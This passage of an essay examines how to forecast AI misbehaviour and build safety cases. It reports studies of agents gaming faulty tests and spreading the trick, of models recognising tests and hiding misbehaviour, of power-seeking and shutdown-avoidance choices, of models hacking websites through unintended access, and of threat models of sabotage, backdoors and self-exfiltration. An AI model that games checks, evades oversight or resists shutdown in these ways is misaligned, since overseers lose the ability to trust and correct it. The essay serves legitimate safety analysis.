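which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record floods and other maxima, suggests how the highest scores should behave. Under an assumption about the shape of the distribution, the share S of questions that score above ψ follows a straight line once ψ is large:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a larger number of questions.

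Suppose that one test question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. On the straight line through these points, the probability becomes its square root each time the number of questions grows tenfold. One question in 10,000 should therefore produce the dangerous answer at least 1 time in 100, and one in 100,000 at least 1 time in 10. Testers who asked each of 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answers. The rule of three would have given them the same upper bound whether or not there were near misses.

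The researchers tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. Forecasts that are too low are the worse mistake for safety, and this happened 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

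In another experiment, the researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company might write for a sales or medical assistant. They asked it questions with two possible answers, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest chance, across the sets of instructions, that the model would choose such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They note that the model's answers to these questions may not match what it does when it isn't given options to choose from.

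Low probabilities can also add up. If a million questions each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 percent. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, and when they started from 1,000 questions, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

All these forecasts assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. But people who want dangerous information will change their questions when the first ones fail, and new users will use the models in new ways. The largest extrapolation was only by a factor of about a thousand, because checking a forecast about billions of questions would have cost too much.

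### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested a more direct method, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe:

1. Take conversations that users had with the previous model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model grade the replies for known kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The rates are the forecast.
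4. After the release, measure the same rates in real use and compare.

Forecasting a deployed model's behavior from a sample of real conversations doesn't require a mathematical model of human conversation, which Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can build. Similarly, a braking test doesn't require a model of friction.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misconduct in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. The typical forecast of a misconduct rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. On the kinds of misconduct where the method could be compared with OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, it was right 92 percent of the time,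 while those tests were right 54 percent of the time.

Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misconduct are always much more common than others, and last year's rates would reflect this too. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay as it was under the previous model. The forecasts did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misconduct, but were no better overall by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. They were more useful for the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, beating the assumption in 8 of them.

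The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. This was apparently mainly because the simulation differed from OpenAI's live system. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error for any kind of misconduct would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes but after the model's release, and used a method they had improved since then, so these were not quite forecasts in the ordinary sense.

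People used the new models somewhat differently from the old ones, but this contributed less to the large errors than the engineering did. That finding is relevant to Landgrebe and Smith's argument, but it comes from successive versions of one chatbot. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result if a model gains very different abilities.

The method also cannot be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10 percent chance of containing one. Jones and colleagues' extrapolation could help if the catastrophe has near misses and the testers know what to look for.

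### A surprise from narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of code with security holes. The models wrote insecure code, as one would expect, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model, and it did not appear when the code was secure or when the examples presented the insecure code as teaching material.

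Experts surveyed before the emergent misalignment result was published considered it highly unexpected, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Turner, Soligo and colleagues. Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that it occurs in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and that a very small adjustment to a network can cause it.

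Betley and colleagues' result counts against predicting a model's behavior from a description of its training. It counts less against forecasting from samples of the model's output, because anyone who asked the altered model ordinary questions could have noticed that something was wrong. A company that tested only what it had changed, in this case the code the model writes, would have missed the failure.

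### When agents learn from one another

Even a good sample of one model's behavior may not predict how many copies of the model will behave when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could submit correct code and fail the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code designed to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

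Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of each member's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the teams' instructions, rather than to being in a team. The sentence stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received it, 30 of 68 cheated, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68 cases.

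The record itself mattered more. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. A small calculation shows what this can do to a forecast. Suppose that 16 agents share a record, and that each cheats with a probability of 4 percent while the record is clean and 94 percent once it contains an accepted cheat. The chance that at least one of them cheats in the first round is

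1 − 0.96¹⁶ ≈ 48 percent.

So in the second round, almost every agent cheats in about half of the teams, and hardly any do in the rest. The average cheating rate is about 47 percent, but a tester who had studied only agents with clean records would have forecast 4 percent. After five rounds, about 96 percent of teams would have seen an agent cheat.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Over three further rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final share was only 12 percent.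 The cheating did not always persist, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result is not a safe basis for ranking the companies, because in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

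Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. Nobody planted the cheat that arose when Google DeepMind researchers set 100 agents to work on 71 open problems in mathematics. After about an hour, when the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one of them found a way to fool the automatic grader. In the next 27 minutes the trick spread through a shared library, and the agents got the other 34 marked as solved, according to the company's account in Import AI (2026). Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that 14 percent of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the cheating.

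Groups can still be predictable despite these results. The 94 percent figure comes from measuring individual agents in the situation that a group creates, and Vaid recommends that testers routinely show agents the graded work of others. But testers have to think of each such situation first, and there will be more of them. Anthropic expects that agents may interact with one another more than people do before anyone understands what makes those interactions go well.

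### Models that recognize tests

A test can also fail to represent real use because the model can distinguish between the two, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This ability undermines the rule of three and every other method that treats test results as a sample of later behavior.

Suppose a model recognizes a share t of its tests and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaves at a rate h the rest of the time, the testers will measure a rate of

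(1 − t) × h.

If t is 99 percent, they will underestimate the true rate by a factor of 100. Running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in this estimate but won't correct it.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a finished transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

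| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls the transcript a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9 to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2 to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.8 to 76% |

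The near-perfect score in the top row shows how well the model can detect a test when asked. It often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The other rows come closer to showing whether the model considers that it is being tested while it works, which matters more, but they count only what it writes down. Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior, though the researchers found signs that it sometimes did.

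Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues, since nearly everything in them is real. Replaying is harder for agents that act on files, websites and other programs, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the systems' responses. At first, when a judge model compared a simulated transcript with a real one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, after the researchers gave the imitator the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, records of past responses and read-only access to some services.

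Replaying recorded conversations still cannot test the case that worries Arvan most, in which a model has real control of a power grid. No such conversation has been recorded, so testers would have to invent one, and the model might detect that it was invented.

### Looking inside

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and those reasons may leave traces in the network. If one model is honest and another only acts honest until a certain date, examining their internal activity might distinguish them when their answers do not. Arvan objects that this evidence is also limited, because researchers can examine a network only in the situations they put it in. That is true, but internal evidence can still change the odds that a model is honest, while more answers of the same kind cannot.

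Early signs suggest that a model's internal activity can help forecast its behavior. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on a set of questions before narrow training of the kind Betley and colleagues used. They could partly predict from these recordings how badly the models would answer each question afterward. Emergent misalignment surprised experts, but it may become partly predictable now that people know to look for it.

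Vaid used a similar technique to study why agents copy accepted cheats. He trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a network's internal activity, to recognize when a small Llama model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means having explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. This fits the idea that acceptance acts as permission, which would help testers guess where else cheating might spread. But the margins of error overlap, and his experiments with different labels are stronger evidence.

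Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inside of neural networks, used to aim for a full account of how they work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have become good enough for Anthropic to use in monitoring its models. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

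The work is urgent partly because a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what it will do. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what had led to them. These cases mostly involve catching misconduct or explaining it afterward, which is easier than forecasting it. A monitor that detects a forbidden action as it begins can prevent harm nobody predicted, if there is still time to stop the action.

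Probes and translators also need testing. To check whether a detector recognizes hidden intentions, researchers need cases where they already know the intention, and the easiest way to create such cases is to train a model to have a particular intention. But a detector that finds every planted intention may still miss one that arose by itself.

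## What can a safety case still claim when the environment cannot be modeled?

Before releasing an AI system, a company may have proofs about parts of the system, test records and a forecast of how often it will misbehave. None of these is enough to show that the system is safe, but somebody has to decide whether to release it. A safety case combines such evidence into a single argument that other people can check. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, say that most regulations and guidelines for critical systems require a documented case of this kind.

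### Claims, evidence and doubts

Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots on the sidewalks of one town. Its main claim is that the robots are acceptably safe for pedestrians there. The engineers break this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

1. No robot goes faster than 6 kilometers an hour. The evidence is a proof about the speed limiter's code and tests of the limiter.
2. A robot can stop within 1 meter. The evidence is a series of braking tests.
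3. A robot detects anyone in its path from at least 2 meters away. The evidence is a set of trials with its cameras.
4. A collision at 6 kilometers an hour rarely causes serious injury. The evidence is medical data on similar accidents.

The argument gives the reason these claims support the main one. If the first three hold, a robot stops before it reaches a stationary pedestrian, and if the fourth holds, the harm is limited when a camera misses someone or a person steps in front of the robot.

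Engineers also record reasons for doubt, called defeaters, such as the possibility that the sidewalk may be icy. If the brakes slow the robot by 2 meters per second every second, it stops in about 0.7 meters. On ice the brakes might be a quarter as effective, and the robot would need 2.8 meters, farther than its cameras can reliably see. The company can fit better tires, keep the robots indoors in freezing weather, or accept the risk and write down why. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that people outside the company help search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

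A proof that the limiter's code is correct remains valid whatever happens in the town. The safety case as a whole is less secure, because applying words such as "acceptably" and "rarely" takes judgment, and a new fact can overturn the conclusion even if the reasoning had no logical mistakes.

People can also write a safety case without seriously looking for reasons to doubt it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had left many hazards unresolved and had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

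### Narrowing the world

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the premise that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so engineers have to state exactly what they are claiming. For a vehicle, much of that statement is the operational design domain. The robot company might restrict its robots to twenty streets that its staff have surveyed, in daylight and above 3 °C, and would then not need a model of how they behave on ice.

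Two standards for road vehicles build on this idea. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with accidents in which nothing breaks. A camera system may work as designed and still fail to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers use test drives and simulations to find unknown hazards, then change the design or restrict the vehicle's use. Nobody expects them to find every hazard, but the company has to argue that the remaining ones are rare enough to be acceptable.

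UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case but lets the company choose the technology and tests. It lists many things that designers might overlook. It also requires the company to keep checking after release whether the claims in its safety case still hold. For example, the company might claim that the robots encounter fewer than one obstacle they cannot classify per 1,000 kilometers. If a new kind of scooter raises the rate to one per 100 kilometers, the company learns that part of its argument has failed, possibly before anyone is hurt.

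These standards make an open world more manageable, but it remains open because the new scooter can still appear on a surveyed street on a warm, dry afternoon.

A self-driving vehicle may operate only in the conditions listed in its operational design domain, such as surveyed streets. A general-purpose assistant has no such list. Its developer can prohibit some uses and block some requests, but everything else is allowed. In the same minute, one model may help a nurse check a dose, a child write an essay and an engineer change a power station's software. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody can anticipate the specific hazards of a model without knowing how people will use it. They think developers can guard such a system only weakly, for very general properties such as obeying the law.

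AI companies therefore tend to limit their safety claims to specific harms rather than specific settings. They argue, for instance, that a model will not help anyone build a biological weapon. This is easier to support than a claim about safety in general, but it has to be true wherever people use the model.

### How a small doubt outweighs a good number

Even a careful safety case leaves some doubt about whether its argument is right. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how much that doubt can matter.

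Suppose an expert is 99 percent confident that a safety device will fail at most once in every 10,000 times that people need it. Let b be this limit, 0.0001, and let x be her doubt, 0.01. If she is right, the chance of failure is at most b. If she is wrong, she has told us nothing about how bad the device is, so we have to allow for the possibility that it always fails. The overall chance of failure can then be as high as

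(1 − x) × b + x × 1 = x + b − xb.

With her numbers, this is 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001, or about 0.0101. That is roughly 1 in 100, a hundred times higher than the limit she was almost sure of. Making the device ten times more reliable would only lower the result to 0.0100. To justify an overall figure of 1 in 1,000, she would need to be 99.91 percent confident in the original limit.

When nobody can model the environment, a safety case is weakened by doubt about whether past measurements will still apply. The robot company may have measured its robots' failure rate very precisely, but a 1 percent chance that the measurement will not apply next winter matters more than the rate itself.

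Bishop and colleagues consider the formula too pessimistic to be useful by itself, but they show that its estimate improves quickly with failure-free trials. The table gives their results for an expert who starts out 99 percent confident that the chance of failure is at most 0.0005.

| Trials without a failure | Highest chance of failure on the next trial |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0030 |
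| 10 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 |

A single success rules out a device that always fails, and further successes make high failure rates less plausible. The figure never drops below 0.0005 unless the expert also thinks the device might have no faults, which is a reasonable view of a very simple device.

But like the rule of three, the calculation assumes the trials are a fair sample of real use. If half of the expert's 1 percent doubt is about whether the surroundings will change, no number of successful trials can bring the worst case below about 1 in 200.

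The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s shows one way of dealing with such doubt. The plan was to claim that the reactor's protection software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. After reviewing the safety case for the whole plant, they found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for a simpler, hardware-based backup system. The regulators accepted this weaker figure, and extensive testing after licensing supported it.

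### Guards and layers

A backup reduces the risk if the main argument is wrong. If a second device fails one time in 100, for reasons unrelated to the first device's failures, the worst-case probability of failure falls from 0.0101 to about 0.0001. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a version of this approach for AI.

They start from what they call the dependability perspective, the traditional view that the people who build and assess a critical system must understand almost completely how it works and what could go wrong. A self-driving car needs an accurate model of the street, but its perception system builds that model with trained networks, which nobody understands that well.

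Bloomfield and Rushby say part of the difficulty is that perception systems work backward from images to the objects that caused them. They would prefer a system that uses its model to predict what the car's camera will capture next and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. They say human perception is believed to work this way. A large prediction error would also signal that something unexpected had happened. This is a long-term hope, and in the meantime they suggest surrounding the main system with simpler ones.

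In their example, a car's main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency brake doesn't classify objects and would stop the car abruptly at the last moment. The engineers add a safety system between the two, with its own, simpler model. It detects an obstruction that might be dangerous and makes the car change lanes early. The safety system doesn't have to be perfect, because its job is to make emergency braking less frequent.

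These backups are a practical answer to Landgrebe and Smith because each needs less information about the street than the main system does and can prevent some accidents involving objects nobody has ever described.

Bloomfield and Rushby say there is little doubt that systems with diverse parts are generally more reliable. But it is hard to show that the parts fail independently, as it is with separately written versions of a program. For example, two cameras behind the same dirty windshield may both miss a cyclist.

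Guards are harder to build for language models. When a model writes a program, an external tool can check it against a precise specification, but nobody has such a specification for good advice about a divorce.

### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of safety argument about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a certain harm, that safeguards will prevent the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies methods from older safety-critical industries to safety cases for frontier AI, including one about models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

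The argument from inability requires the least knowledge of the environment. In an example Barrett and colleagues examine, the developer claims that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it would not help attackers with conventional attacks "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards", and poses no risk of new kinds of attack. If skilled testers with good tools cannot get a working attack out of the model, the developer does not need to know who the attackers are or what they want. But what a model can do depends partly on its surroundings. Someone may later connect it to better tools, or a new, easier kind of target may appear. A developer can allow for this by requiring a wide margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. That margin shrinks as models become more capable, and eventually the argument no longer works.

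An argument from safeguards, which Barrett and colleagues call a control argument, requires the developer to know every route by which the model could cause harm. This is easier for a model running on the company's own servers than for a car on a street, because the company's engineers built most of the environment and can list its connections and permissions, but the list can be wrong. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, describes an Anthropic test in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it later reviewed its records.

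The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in another safeguard. Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anyone who relied on the filters during that time would have reasoned validly from a false premise. Both problems arose because the company didn't know the state of its own systems, which are much easier to inspect than a street. Neither arose because a complex system was impossible to model.

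A safety case can use the argument from trustworthiness, which holds that a trustworthy system would try to behave well anywhere. This argument seems to need no model of the environment, but its evidence comes from a limited number of settings and has to support a conclusion about all the others. The evidence is even weaker if the system recognizes tests. A well-meaning AI can also make mistakes, such as damaging a market that it doesn't understand. Even if this argument establishes what the system will try to do, somebody still has to consider the effects of its actions.

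When such an argument depends on many components, each one must be very likely to be true. Barrett and colleagues took a small part of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3 percent confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With a hundred components, they would need about 99.95 percent confidence in each. They think such confidence would be very hard to achieve, especially for judgments about the future, and say it is an open question whether practical methods can provide enough confidence when the possible harms are catastrophic.

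A safety case is more reliable when separate arguments support the same conclusion. Suppose a developer argues both that a model is unable to cause harm and that safeguards would stop it if it tried, and each argument has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, there is only a 1 percent chance that both are wrong. The chance is higher if both arguments depend on the same assumption, such as that tests reveal the model's abilities. If the model can hide its abilities, testers may conclude that it is harmless and also install safeguards that are too weak to stop it.

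Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models in place of human experts to estimate the probabilities, with a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for combining the opinions of several experts. Outsiders can check the resulting number more easily because repeating the procedure with models is easier than reconvening a panel of people. However, several models may all overlook the same danger.

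### What Anthropic claims

AI companies have begun to publish documents that resemble safety cases. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models up to July 15, including Model 2, which only its own staff can use.

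The chapter on misalignment, which roughly means a model doing things that a well-informed person would find clearly objectionable, makes eight claims. It treats the risk from each kind of misalignment as a product:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

As thezvi remarks, this is true by definition, but it helps only if someone can estimate the three terms. Anthropic mostly estimates them in words such as "unlikely" and "low".

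The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably can't undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving signs. Several later claims depend on this one, because Anthropic infers from the absence of signs that nothing serious is wrong. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if the first were false. Unlike the components in Barrett and colleagues' calculation, the claims are therefore not independent, and one mistake could undermine most of the case.

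The open-world problem arises in Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model might lead to a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, hiding back doors in code and copying itself to outside computers. It claims that dangers outside this list add little to the risk. This amounts to saying that it has listed the important situations in advance, which people cannot do in an open world. But thezvi objects that a list of eight dangers the company has already prepared for is not a fair sample of the dangers it will meet. The chapter also leaves out honest mistakes and careless code, which may cause a good deal of harm without any misalignment.

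Anthropic lists some defeaters for its own argument: the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger, they may recognize tests more often than it thinks, and some may misbehave only in circumstances that are hard to find. These doubts seem to have affected the conclusion. In February, Anthropic rated the risk as very low. By thezvi's account, its claims still supported a rating of "very low" for the covered risks, but the company settled on "low" because it had become less certain. Doubt about the argument raised the rating, much as it dominates the result in Bishop and colleagues' formula.

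### Who checks the case

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

Another METR team had much better access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic had told the public that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly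 Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report, where it put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 has little effect on the danger, but it affects whether a warning goes off in time. It also shows why reviewers need to see the evidence as well as the conclusion. Readers of their reviews need the evidence too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot look for defeaters in the removed evidence and have to rely on METR's judgment.

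Outside checks will soon be more common. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The agreement is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

It is less clear what the auditors will check. The companies have until the end of January to write standards for their internal controls, so they may hire the auditors before the standards exist. The "critical areas" that the controls must monitor have also not been fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the American outlet Semafor. Auditors of aircraft software can use an established standard for how much evidence each level of risk requires,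 but Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that frontier AI had no such standard.

### What a weak case is worth

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in January 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. By "high-assurance" he meant safety cases that show the risk of an existential catastrophe is well below 1 percent. He thought the technical problems were too hard to solve in that time and that competing companies would not accept the necessary delays.

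Under Bishop and colleagues' formula, a company can show that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 only if its doubt about its whole argument is also below 1 in 1,000. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident that a list of eight dangers is complete. More testing would not help much, because the doubt is about situations nobody has thought to test.

A weaker case can still be useful if its authors are honest about its weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". It also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR still agreed with the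 conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Because Anthropic had written its argument down, outsiders could find the errors and work out what evidence was missing.

The same document could do harm if executives or regulators treated "very low" as an established fact, as happened with the Nimrod. How much a weak case can justify depends on the stakes and whether people can reverse the decision. A company that is 99 percent confident in its argument might reasonably put twenty slow delivery robots on the sidewalk, watch them closely and withdraw them if something goes wrong. The same confidence would be a poor reason to give an AI control of a power grid, where the remaining 1 percent could include a failure that nobody has time to correct.

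## Are people and ecosystems harder or easier to predict than AI?

A power company checks an engineer's qualifications, trains her and watches her work before letting her run the control room at night, but it does not ask for a safety case about her. Societies routinely give dangerous work to people nobody has verified, and they depend on seas and forests nobody can model. If that is reasonable, it may be unfair to ask for more from AI. Whether it is unfair depends on how well anyone can predict people and ecosystems, and on what limits the damage when predictions fail.

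### Lives and choices

In 2017, 160 teams of researchers competed to predict how families' lives would turn out. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of this contest, the Fragile Families Challenge. The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Repeated interviews between the child's birth and ninth birthday gave the teams 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families. For half of the families, the teams also received six outcomes from when the child was fifteen, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and they had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

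The organizers scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where y is the true outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average in the data that the teams had. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who guesses the average for every family scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the formula squares the errors, a score of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only 1 − √0.8, or about 11 percent. If guessing the average grade is typically wrong by 0.7 of a grade point, the best model is wrong by about 0.63. A simple regression with four variables did nearly as well.

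The organizers might have picked six unusually difficult outcomes. To check, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. The outcomes that were easier to predict were mostly ones that change slowly or regularly, such as height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For height, a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did about as well as the best of the thousands of models. The results so far cover half of the families, and newer methods might do somewhat better than the standard ones the researchers used.

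In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the study to learn why predictions of life outcomes fail. They think the reasons may apply widely. One difficulty is that a survey at age nine cannot include a parent's death or an inspiring teacher at age twelve.

A forecaster can score near zero on individual families and still predict the total for a group very accurately. Suppose landlords evict 6 percent of families like these. A forecaster who knows only this rate gives every family a 6 percent chance of eviction and scores an R² of 0. But she can also predict that about 600 out of 10,000 families will be evicted, and if the evictions are independent, she will usually be right to within 50. Insurers rely on this kind of forecast. It fails when something affects many families at once, such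 as a recession.

People are also fairly predictable when they have only a few options and the forecaster has just watched them choose. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 trained further on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In a typical experiment, participants repeatedly choose between two slot machines and learn which one pays better. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialized models in all but one experiment. It typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the specialized models. These figures are converted from average negative log probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56. Centaur also did well on some experiments unlike those in its training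 data, including a set of logic puzzles.

Critics suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts to predict people's choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of a person's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) deleted the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order always to press J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models did. It did best with the real instructions, so it used them to some extent. A shortcut can still predict accurately as long as people keep behaving in the same way, but it may stop working when the task changes.

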